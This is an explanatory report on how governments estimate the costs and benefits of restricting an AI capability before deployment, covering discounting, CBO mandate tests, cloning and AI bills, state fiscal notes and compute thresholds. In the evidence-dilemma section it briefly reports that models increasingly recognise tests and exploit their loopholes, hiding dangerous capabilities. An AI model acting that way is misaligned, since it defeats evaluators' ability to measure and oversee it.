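# Estimating the costs and benefits of restricting an AI capability before it has been deployed

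## What has to be estimated, and who requires it

Governments restrict technologies by banning them, licensing their suppliers, limiting what they may do or delaying their release. An AI restriction is any rule that does one of these things to a capability or to people's access to it. A capability is something a system can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or coaching a novice through laboratory work with a pathogen. Estimating the costs and benefits of restricting a capability means working out, usually in money, how much better or worse off people would be with the rule than without it. Economists have done this for decades with pesticides, cars and power stations, and they have generally had some record of how the product, or a similar one, performed in use.

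A government that restricts an AI capability before anyone deploys it has no deployment evidence, meaning data on benefits and harms from real use. Its analysts must rely on tests, forecasts and analogies instead. An ex ante estimate is one that analysts make before a rule takes effect. Most official estimates are ex ante, but this one also comes before the technology has been used. The missing evidence may not become available later either. Analysts make an ex post estimate after the rule has taken effect, using observed outcomes, but if a ban works, they cannot count the accidents it prevented or the products it blocked.

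The capabilities at issue mostly appear first in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Sexton (2026) points out in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that the models in this group, and the abilities that distinguish them, keep changing. Lawmakers have mostly defined the group by the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the California and New York statutes. A developer knows this amount before release, but estimating costs and benefits requires knowing how the model will help and harm people, which nobody knows yet.

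### The evidence dilemma

David Collingridge described this difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its effects, and that once the effects are plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

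A United Nations scientific panel reached much the same view in July 2026, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) recorded: clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late to use. (The agreement is worth a little less than it seems, since Yoshua Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other.)

Testing before release narrows the gap without closing it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in real work, and when they do, an analyst who relies on them will overstate the benefits a ban gives up. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed and the analyst would understate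 the harm a ban prevents. The same appraisal can contain both errors. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, though the developers had no measurement of the size of that harm.

Waiting to restrict a capability also does more harm when nobody can undo the release. A company can switch off a model that it hosts on its own machines, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

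Writers on AI policy disagree about how much evidence a government should demand before it acts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of certain risks, and that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry did around 1985. The tobacco precedent is an imperfect fit because evidence of harm from use was already available. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had published the finding that smoking causes lung cancer, based on long observation of smokers. A government considering an unreleased AI capability has no such evidence. This difference does not undermine the paper's proposal for early regulation whose first aim is to produce evidence.

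In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a working group that advised California's governor proposes counting modeling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group adds that early choices about design and governance create lasting path dependence. That is as much a reason to be careful as to act early, since a premature ban can become as entrenched as a premature product. The analyst also cannot simply borrow a settled method from another field. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risks, and note that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones.

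The dilemma names two possible mistakes and gives the size of neither. A cost-benefit estimate is an attempt to supply the sizes.

### The basic account

The account itself is short:

Net benefit = harms averted − compliance and enforcement costs − forgone benefits

Every term is a difference from the baseline, which is the analyst's account of what would happen without the restriction. Harms averted are the losses that would occur under the baseline but not under the rule. Where a loss is uncertain, the analyst multiplies its size by its probability. Harms averted include only marginal risk, which is the harm the capability adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Compliance cost is what regulated parties spend to obey the rule, and enforcement cost is what the government spends to make them comply.

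Forgone benefit is the value that users and producers would have gained from whatever the restriction delays or prevents. Much of it is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $50 a month for a tool priced at $20 loses $30 a month if the tool is never released, and the loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

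Costs and harms fall in different years, so the analyst discounts them to a common date. A sum X that arrives in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. In an invented example, a ban would remove a 5 percent chance of a $20 billion accident ten years from now, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. For simplicity, all the ban's costs fall next year.

| Line | Undiscounted | Present value at 3% | Present value at 7% |
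|---|---|---|---|
| Harms averted (year 10) | $1,000m | $744m | $508m |
| Compliance and enforcement (year 1) | −$40m | −$39m | −$37m |
| Forgone benefits (year 1) | −$600m | −$583m | −$561m |
| **Net benefit** | **$360m** | **$123m** | **−$90m** |

A ban can pass a cost-benefit test at a 3 percent discount rate and fail at 7 percent, even if no one changes their view of the technology. Restrictions on new capabilities are sensitive to the discount rate because their costs tend to start immediately, while the harms they target may be years away.

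The choice of baseline can change the result as much. If a foreign supplier would offer the same capability anyway, the ban might avert only half the harm, but users might also keep half the benefit. At 3 percent, the net benefit then shrinks to about $42 million. If the foreign version reaches criminals but not ordinary users, the ban averts half the harm while users still lose the full benefit, for a net loss of about $249 million. An analyst who adjusts only the harms or only the benefits for substitutes can therefore get the sign of the net benefit wrong.

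The estimate also depends on how long the restriction lasts. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews federal rules for the White House, calculates in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* that a cost of $200 million every year in perpetuity has a present value of $2.9 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. At the same rate, a one-time saving of $200 million is equivalent to only $14 million a year. A permanent ban is therefore about fourteen times as costly as a one-year pause with the same annual cost. At 3 percent, the present value of the permanent cost would be $6.7 billion.

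Official analyses follow the same plan at greater length. In October 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analyzed a proposal to relax emission standards for some oil and gas wells. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) has separate parts for the baseline, compliance costs, changes in economic surplus, and emissions with their health effects. The agency totals the surplus for 2027 to 2050, discounts it to 2025, and qualitatively discusses the provisions it did not quantify. EPA could start from 2023 production data for wells already in operation, but no comparable data exist for an AI capability that has not been deployed.

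### Who must produce an estimate

How many of these costs and benefits get estimated depends on who is considering the restriction. In the US Congress, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the costs of bills. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires it to estimate how nearly every bill that a full committee approves would affect federal spending and revenue. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 also requires CBO to identify any private-sector mandate, meaning a duty or prohibition that the bill would impose on private parties, and assess whether its direct cost exceeds a threshold of $100 million a year in 1996 dollars. A ban on an AI capability would be such a mandate, as was the ban on human cloning whose cost CBO once estimated. Neither statute requires CBO to estimate the harm that a bill would prevent.

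Federal agencies have a wider duty when they write rules. Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* recounts that the White House has required cost-benefit analysis of most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, now governs this process. It directs agencies to regulate only when the benefits justify the costs, and to send significant rules to OIRA for review. Agencies must do the fullest analysis for economically significant rules. OIRA's May 2026 list, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), defines these as rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or with a material adverse effect on, for example, a sector, competition, jobs or public safety. The second half of that definition matters for a capability with no sales yet, because a rule that blocks it may have no measurable annual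 effect.

The method comes from Circular A-4, guidance that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent body, first issued in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), the new text lowered the discount rate, had agencies examine who gains and who loses, and counted the global effects of climate change. Executive Order 14192, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the one of September 17, 2003. The 2003 version is therefore in force in late 2026, and under it agencies must show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. Anyone comparing a current estimate with one from 2024 needs to know which circular the agency followed, because the 2023 text had a default rate of 2 percent, at which the accident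 in the example above is worth $820 million today.

A formal duty to estimate costs and benefits produces fewer estimates than one might expect. American Action Forum's *A Curious "Deregulatory" Cost-adding Rule* (2026) counted 14 rulemakings with a quantified analysis in a week of 2026 when agencies published 36 proposed and 72 final rules. In another week, the same group found eight, against 46 proposed and 66 final rules. Many of the other rules are routine. But in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) object that since January 2025 the administration has directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, regardless of their benefits and costs.

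The European Commission must prepare an impact assessment, a formal analysis of a proposal's costs and benefits, when it expects significant economic, social or environmental effects. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment. This requirement applies to the Commission's own proposal. The Commission completed its assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before the Council and the Parliament added the duties on general-purpose models, so its analysts never estimated the costs and benefits of the part of the law that bears most directly on frontier AI.

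UK departments write impact assessments under the government's Better Regulation Framework, using appraisal methods from the Treasury's *Green Book*. Ministers revised the framework in 2023 and set the threshold for independent scrutiny at a net direct cost to business of £10 million a year. The measured cost may be small when the restricted product is not yet on sale. In California, an agency whose regulation would have an economic impact above $50 million in a year must submit a standardized assessment to the state's Department of Finance. This requirement does not cover statutes such as SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The legislature's fiscal committees look mainly at costs to the state itself.

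### What escapes analysis

Executive Order 12866 applies to agency statements of general applicability and future effect, so it does not cover acts of Congress or instructions to a single firm. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions one such instruction, the June 2026 directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models over national-security concerns.

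The order also exempts rules that pertain to a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, but it still covers rules on procurement and on the import or export of non-defense goods and services. A general licensing rule for exports of a commercial AI model would therefore ordinarily need analysis, but a control on a weapon would not. The Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments, has its own military and foreign affairs exemption, without the exception for exports. An agency can therefore have to submit an analysis to OIRA without having to give the public a chance to correct it.

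Two other exemptions are broader. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules by removing old ones, but it exempts rules issued for military, national-security, and homeland-security functions. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act excludes provisions necessary for national security, so a bill banning an AI capability on that ground could receive a budget estimate but no mandate estimate. Agencies can still do the analysis under these exemptions. But a government that restricts a capability before deployment will often give security reasons, and it can then act with little evidence from deployment and no obligation to estimate what it is giving up.

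### Three kinds of estimate

The resulting figures measure different things, although press reports and lobbyists' briefs quote them all as "the cost" of a rule. A budget score covers changes in government spending and revenue. A compliance-cost estimate covers what regulated parties spend to obey the rule. A full social cost-benefit analysis covers gains and losses to everyone, whether or not money changes hands. Suppose that of the $40 million for compliance and enforcement in the invented ban, companies spend $35 million and the government spends $5 million. A budget score would count the $5 million, a compliance-cost estimate would count the $35 million, and a social cost-benefit analysis would count both, along with the ban's other gains and losses.

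| Estimate | What it counts | Result for the invented ban, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Budget score | Government spending and revenue | $5m cost |
| Compliance-cost estimate | Spending by regulated parties | $35m cost |
| Social cost-benefit analysis | All gains and losses | $640m cost, $1,000m harms averted |

The ban would look cheap in the budget score whatever its merits. The capability is not on sale, so a ban would remove little tax revenue, and CBO's conventional estimates leave out effects on the overall size of the economy. Compliance is also cheap, since a company spends little to refrain from selling something it has never sold. Only the social analysis includes the accident and the $600 million that users and producers would have gained. The $5 million therefore doesn't show that the ban costs almost nothing, as a supporter might claim, because it excludes the largest cost.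 An opponent who cites the $35 million as pure loss is ignoring the purpose of the rule.

A policy can also have a large effect on the budget but a small one on social net benefit. Social analysis treats a tax payment as a transfer, in which the government's gain cancels the taxpayer's loss, while a budget score counts it in full. In Leiserson's example, the US Treasury announced measures in 2024 against a tax-avoidance strategy among large partnerships and estimated that they would raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the next administration moved to reverse one of them, its cost-benefit analysis included only one material effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs, and left out the revenue. For the same reason, fines under an AI licensing law would improve its budget score but leave its social net benefit roughly unchanged.

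Of the three, only the social analysis can show whether a restriction is worth having, and it also depends most on the missing evidence. Analysts who cannot estimate the harm sometimes use break-even analysis, in which they calculate how likely or how large the harm would have to be for the restriction's benefits to equal its costs. This is better than omitting the harm, which would count it as zero in the total.

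## How budget offices score a ban

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a bill that bans something is often only two or three pages long. It covers what the government would spend on enforcement, what it would collect in penalties, and whether the ban would cost private parties more than a threshold set in law.

Budget offices estimate enforcement spending mostly by counting staff. CBO's *S. 278, Kids Off Social Media Act* (2025) assumes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would need three more lawyers and technologists, at about $235,000 each, to enforce a bill that would bar children under 13 from holding social media accounts. With inflation, that comes to $4 million from 2025 to 2030. CBO calls this "spending subject to appropriation" because Congress would still have to approve the money.

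Penalties count as federal revenue, so a ban can look better for the Treasury if companies break it. CBO often expects penalties to raise very little. For S. 278, it could not tell how often businesses would break the rules or whether the FTC would seek fines rather than other remedies, and it estimated that the revenue would be insignificant. For S. 836, a bill on children's online privacy, however, CBO (2026) expected the budgetary effects to come mainly from civil penalties and FTC spending.

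### The mandate test

The remaining step is the test for private-sector mandates under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. CBO adds up the direct costs of all such mandates in a bill and checks whether the total would exceed a threshold in any of the first five years the mandates apply. The threshold is adjusted for inflation and is $214 million in 2026. CBO then reports one of four results: no mandates, mandates with a total cost below the threshold, mandates with a total cost above it, or mandates whose cost it cannot determine. It can report any of these without giving a dollar figure.

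Few bills exceed the threshold. CBO's *Private-Sector Mandates in Federal Legislation*, with figures up to about 2012, covers nearly 9,000 legislative proposals, of which 16 percent contained private-sector mandates. Of those, 25 percent had costs over the threshold and 59 percent were under it. CBO could not determine the cost of the remaining 16 percent, generally because an agency had not yet written the regulations that would define the mandate's scope.

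Exceeding the threshold has few legal consequences for a ban on private activity. If a member objects, neither chamber may consider a bill that imposes large unfunded mandates on state and local governments, but the act has no equivalent rule for mandates on companies. For those mandates, the test only requires disclosure, so its influence depends on who reads the result.

### What a direct cost includes

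Title 2 of the U.S. Code defines the direct cost of a private-sector mandate as what the private sector must spend to comply. CBO interprets this broadly and also counts lost income. Otherwise, many bans would have no direct cost, since a company can comply by doing nothing. For a ban on producing or selling a good, CBO measures the net income sellers would lose. Its estimate for the Synthetic Drug Control Act of 2011, for example, included lost sales of the chemicals the bill would have banned.

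The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts the net income a company would lose under a ban, which is its lost sales minus what it saves by no longer making and supporting the product. An AI developer may sell a new product for less than it costs to run in order to win customers. A ban on that product could have no measured cost in its early years, even if CBO had forecast the sales perfectly. CBO also assumes that companies will comply as efficiently as they can, and it excludes anything they would have to spend anyway under existing laws and professional standards.

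Several larger effects fall outside the definition. CBO leaves out a bill's effects on gross domestic product, employment and inflation. It assigns the whole cost to the party that must obey, even if that party passes the cost on to customers or workers, because CBO considers who ultimately pays to be beyond the scope of the act. The definition also excludes the harms that a ban would prevent, and it excludes consumer surplus because users who never get a product have neither spent money to comply nor lost income.

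The act makes congressional committees responsible for assessing benefits. When a committee reports a bill with a mandate, its report must assess the mandate's expected costs and benefits, including effects on health and safety, in numbers if practicable. These assessments can be very thin. In March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 50 to 0 for a bill that would force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the app's distribution in the United States, where it had 170 million users. Four days later the committee published its report, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024). CBO's cost estimate was not yet available, and the committee's statement on mandates adopted CBO's estimate.

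### Bans on things nobody sells yet

The clearest precedent for banning an AI capability before deployment is the proposed ban on human cloning. In July 2001 the House was considering a bill to make it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to clone a human being or to ship or import a cloned embryo. CBO's *H.R. 2505, Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001) treated the ban as a mandate on both public and private bodies. Government and industry sources told CBO that there was "limited, if any" human cloning under way. CBO concluded that the ban would impose minimal costs, well below the threshold for such mandates, then $113 million for the private sector. It also expected few prosecutions and therefore a negligible effect on the budget.

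CBO reached the same result when the bill returned in 2003. This time it said costs would be minimal over the next five years, but its evidence was again that very little cloning was then taking place, so it was using current activity as a five-year forecast.

The same document, the House Judiciary Committee's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003* (2003), shows that members did argue about the future. The committee cited scientists who had announced that they would try to produce the first human clone. Opponents of a complete ban warned that it would damage stem cell research, and the committee answered that adult stem cells were already helping patients. An amendment to permit cloning for embryonic stem cells failed 12 to 19. The official estimate included no figure for the research benefits that members were voting to forgo.

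The cloning figure was probably about right as a five-year estimate. Scientists did not derive stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013, and no company would have earned much from the technique by 2008. The method is riskier for software, which can reach a mass market much faster. If Congress had considered a ban on general-purpose chatbots in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CBO would have found few sales to count, even though chatbots went on to earn billions of dollars within the five-year window.

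A budget estimate can even show a ban on government research as a gain. CBO's *H.R. 1919, Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act* (2025) assessed a bill that would have prohibited the Federal Reserve from creating, testing or studying a central bank digital currency, an electronic form of money that the Fed would issue. CBO found that ending the studies would save administrative costs and slightly increase the money the Fed sends to the Treasury. It found no private-sector mandate, because the prohibition applied to the Fed. The estimate had no category for the value a digital dollar might have had to its users.

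### The AI bills of 2026

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets foreign entities that illicitly access the technical characteristics of American AI models to copy those models or improve their own. It would direct federal agencies to identify these entities, impose export controls and sanctions on them, and share information about the threat with American model owners. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated the federal cost at $35 million from 2026 to 2031, or $7 million a year starting in 2027. This would cover five full-time employees and operating expenses, including online platforms for sharing threat information.

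The bill would also impose a private-sector mandate, because it would bar Americans from some currently legal business with the sanctioned entities and require some Americans to monitor transactions and block assets. CBO defined the cost of the mandate as any income or profit lost because of it. CBO expected the bill to affect few people or companies, and judged the cost to be well below $214 million. That may well be correct, but it is an estimate of lost business with a small group of foreign firms. It doesn't cover what the thefts cost American developers or how many of them the bill would stop.

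CBO's score of the Chip Security Act depended more on the form of the restriction than on its size. The bill would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use security mechanisms such as location trackers or on-site audits. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated a federal cost of $12 million over 2026 to 2031, for ten employees at an average of $240,000 each a year. CBO expected the government to deny more export licenses as a result, but it did not count the new license conditions as mandates, because exporters already need a license for these chips and the law does not presume they will get one. The only mandate it found was a requirement to supply information on request, which would apply to companies that help produce, sell or transfer the chips but need no license themselves.

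CBO therefore leaves sales lost to a denied license out of the mandate's cost, although economists have tried to measure such losses for earlier chip controls. The same reasoning could apply to AI models. A law that first required developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model would impose a mandate. If that law gave no presumption of approval and Congress later tightened the conditions until almost nobody qualified, CBO might not count the change as a new mandate, although it would count a ban with the same effect.

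CBO checked both bills for mandates even though they concern foreign threats, so the act's exclusion for provisions necessary for national security evidently does not cover every bill with a security purpose.

### What an existing market changes

CBO will conclude that a ban has a large cost, even with poor data, if the market already exists. A 2024 bill proposed to stop data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries or companies they control. Brokers keep their buyers and sales figures private, so CBO acknowledged in *H.R. 7520, Protecting Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024* (2024) that the value of the banned sales was considerably uncertain. But because the wider data market was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, CBO concluded that the cost would exceed the threshold, then $200 million.

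The data brokers' sales were about as hard to observe as the future income from a new AI product, but CBO had a large market to reason from. Vermont's Joint Fiscal Office also had an existing market to work with when it estimated that a ban on flavored tobacco and e-cigarette products would cost the state between $7.1 million and $14.2 million in tax revenue in fiscal year 2027. Vermont was already taxing those products, whereas an unreleased AI capability brings in no tax revenue.

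A low estimate can also come from the belief that companies already do what the bill requires. CBO judged that the mandates in S. 278 would cost platforms little because the platforms already complied voluntarily or could easily do so. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, disputed this in *KOSMA's "Low Cost" Is a High Price for Speech*, arguing that asking users to confirm that they are 13 is very different from being liable for knowing their age. NetChoice has an interest in a high figure, but its objection is fair, because a company's current practice is a poor guide to its costs if the law would hold it to a stricter standard.

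In other cases CBO says it cannot estimate the cost. S. 2934, which the Senate passed in April 2026, would stop companies from using American courts to enforce certain foreign judgments and arbitration awards, for instance where US sanctions had prevented someone from carrying out a contract. CBO's *S. 2934, Protecting Americans from Russian Litigation Act of 2025* (2026) defines the cost of the mandate as the value of the awards and settlements that claimants would otherwise have won. CBO had no information on their total value and said it could not estimate whether the cost would exceed the threshold. CBO (2024) also could not determine the cost of requiring notices from websites and apps that store data in China, because the number of companies affected depended on guidance that the FTC had not published.

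CBO's estimate for S. 2934 is awkward to reconcile with its cloning estimate. Both bills would take away income that people might have earned, and CBO had no figures for that income in either case. Yet it reported an unknown cost for the lost awards and a minimal cost for the lost cloning. The distinction makes sense if CBO had good reason to expect no cloning business within five years. It makes much less sense for an AI capability that a developer has already built and plans to release, because the capability has no sales only because it has not launched.

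### How the estimate comes out near zero

To apply the test to the hypothetical ban from the first section, suppose that developers would have earned $200 million of the $600 million in forgone benefits as profit, and users would have received the other $400 million as surplus.

| Item | Mandate test, based on current sales | Mandate test, based on forecast sales | Social cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
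| Companies' compliance spending | $35m | $35m | $35m |
| Developers' lost profit | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| Users' lost surplus | Not counted | Not counted | $400m |
| Government enforcement | In the budget score | In the budget score | $5m |
| **Total cost** | **$35m** | **$235m** | **$640m** |
| Against the $214m threshold | Under | Over | Does not apply |

If analysts count only current activity, the cost of the ban is the $35 million of compliance spending. A simple prohibition, with no audits or reporting duties, would cost almost nothing. The estimate would be equally low for a trivial product and a very valuable one, provided nobody had started to sell either. It also depends on timing, since the same ban could fall below the threshold the month before a product's launch and exceed it a year later.

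The statute doesn't require this result. The test covers five years, and CBO already counts income that a ban would prevent, so an analyst with a credible sales forecast could put the ban in the middle column of the table. The estimate would still omit the users' surplus, which is the largest item.

Bans on government purchases have a similar problem with substitutes. The BIOSECURE Act would stop federal agencies from contracting with certain foreign biotechnology companies. In *H.R. 8333, BIOSECURE Act* (2024), CBO assumed that agencies could buy similar goods and services elsewhere at comparable cost, so total spending would hardly change, but warned that this assumption might fail. Spending would rise if substitutes cost more, but it could fall if there were none, because agencies might buy nothing. The budget score would then count the loss of something agencies could not replace as a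 saving. A ban on government use of a new AI capability with no close rival could produce the same kind of saving.

### Why CBO stops where it does

CBO has good reasons for keeping to a narrow question. Under the act, it has to determine whether direct costs exceed a fixed sum, and Congress needs the answer before it votes. Others can check staff numbers, existing sales and current practice. A forecast of income from an unreleased AI product would rest largely on information from the company that wants to release it, which has a strong incentive to make the figure large. Because CBO serves both parties, it would also have to defend its choice of forecast each time.

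Adding forgone benefits to the estimate could also bias it. If CBO counted the value users would lose but not the accidents they would avoid, its figures would make every safety restriction look worse than it is. Leaving out both at least avoids a built-in bias toward one side.

Some members of Congress have wanted a broader test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act*, bills introduced in 2021 would have extended the act to "reasonably foreseeable" indirect costs, such as lost revenue, and allowed members to block bills over private-sector mandates. The House passed similar legislation in four successive Congresses, from the 112th to the 115th. This change would make it harder to treat a future product as worthless, but it would count more of a ban's costs without counting more of its benefits.

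The defense justifies the figure CBO produces. It doesn't justify presenting "under the threshold" as a finding that a ban would cost society little, as advocates often do. It also doesn't fully justify the word "minimal" when nobody knows what a product would earn. CBO has a category for costs it cannot determine, which would usually be more accurate for a capability close to release.

### The GUARD Act and budget offices abroad

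A CBO estimate for the GUARD Act (S. 3062) would be a useful test, but CBO does not appear to have published one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office. It would ban AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personal or emotional relationship, for anyone under 18. The substitute text in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) would make companies freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation.

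CBO could not estimate the cost of this bill as it did for the cloning ban, because companies already offer AI companions to the public. It would have to consider the cost of checking every user's age, including adults, and the income companies would lose from minors and from adults who refused the check. It also could not easily reuse the reasoning from S. 278, unless companies were already verifying ages to the standard this bill requires.

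Budget offices in other countries generally have a different job. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility scrutinizes the costing of tax and welfare measures, and Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimates the financial cost of proposals when members or committees ask. Neither has a routine duty like CBO's to test each bill for its cost to private parties. If either office costed an AI ban, it would naturally produce a budget score covering enforcement spending and any change in revenue.

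### State fiscal notes

American states write fiscal notes, which estimate how a bill would affect the state's own budget and sometimes local governments' budgets. California has come closest to estimating the cost of restricting frontier AI before deployment. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take safety measures before training models that used at least $100 million of computing power. A California Assembly committee analysis described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Estimates of the bill's cost are harder to find than arguments about it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and an analysis for the California Legislature estimated that it would cost the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year.

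A proposed ballot initiative would go further by creating a commission that could, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a frontier company's AI capabilities. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Department of Finance estimated that running the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties on the companies. They also recognized that companies might change their research or investment plans in response, and that lower profits or employment in California would affect tax revenue, but they called this uncertain and gave no figure. State fiscal estimates do not include the value to users of any capabilities the commission delayed.

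Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, set duties for companies and public bodies that develop or use AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) found that the law needed no appropriation. It assumed that developers and users would comply, and could not estimate revenue from penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It did not estimate private companies' costs.

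The state's Judicial Department had disagreed, saying it would need $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for probation services, because it interpreted the law as covering any work done inside an electronic system. Legislative staff set this request aside because they assumed a narrower definition of AI and thought agencies would have time to ask for money later.

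Two years later, when the legislature was rewriting the law, the staff explained their earlier reasoning in *SB 26-189* (2026). In 2024 they had assumed that the law would not apply to any existing state computer system, since most of those systems followed rules that people had programmed. After the law passed, software companies built generative AI into many ordinary business products that agencies already used, so the law could apply to an agency that had not chosen to adopt AI. The state's technology office had to catalog the systems it used, assess their risks and bring them into compliance.

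The 2026 note estimated that the new bill would cost $56,286, for part of one lawyer's time. Its baseline was the state's existing budget, which was assumed to already include the money needed to begin carrying out the 2024 law. Neither note counted the state's compliance cost as a cost of the 2024 law, which had caused it. The first left it out because the systems were not yet in place, and the second because the money was already in the baseline.

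## Defining the restriction, the baseline and the cost of compliance

Colorado's staff reached two low figures for one law because of their assumptions about what it covered and what the state would spend anyway. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI restriction has to make assumptions about the same two things, and these often affect the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

### Choosing what to restrict

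Suppose a government is worried about a model that can find and exploit software flaws. It could ban training the model, ban only its release, ban only certain uses, or limit access to vetted users such as security firms.

A training ban costs the most, because developers mostly train general-purpose models and the ban removes everything a model would have done, including work unrelated to hacking. A ban on release lets the developer keep using the model in-house, which preserves some of the benefit but also the risk that someone steals the model. A ban on particular uses leaves the rest of the market alone, but the authorities have to monitor many users instead of a few developers. Vetting keeps most of the defensive value if it works, but someone has to pay for it.

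The analyst needs a definition of the restriction precise enough that two people would agree on what it covers. Such definitions are hard to write, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) show in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the computing power that AI companies use to make models more capable, with a definition that companies cannot evade by relabeling their work. Counting everything a company does would prevent this evasion, but they propose a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining computing power for safety and outsiders can still use the models. They would still rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, so an analyst estimating the cost of such a rule should include the value of the harmless work it would stop.

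The duration also needs a definition. Many restrictions fall between a one-year pause and a permanent ban because a legislature passes them for a year and then renews them. If the chance of renewal each year is p, the expected length is 1 / (1 − p) years. A "one-year" moratorium with an 80 percent chance of renewal each year therefore has an expected length of five years, and an analyst who counts only one year of costs leaves out most of the total.

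Some proposals have no date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. To estimate the cost of such a limit, the analyst has to forecast how fast monitoring research will progress.

### Compute thresholds

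The European and Californian laws use thresholds based on training computation. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that such thresholds spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, because training a leading model costs millions of dollars. But it recommends using them as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since computation does not measure how harmful a model may be.

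The cost of a restriction depends partly on its threshold, which determines how many companies and models have to comply. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed reporting duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. At $100 an hour, that would be $500,000 a year. This estimate can be right only if the department guessed correctly which models exceed the threshold, and developers usually keep that information secret.

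On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had generally assumed higher numbers. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a rule based only on a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. He added that such a rule had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation.

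A 10^26 rule could still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure. The statement covers only most of the year's models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that it is consistent with the company's largest models having used more compute. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under California's SB 53. But an analyst who had assumed that every leading Claude model was above it would have counted too many covered models. They would have overestimated both the compliance cost and the harms averted, because the rule would not cover some capable models.

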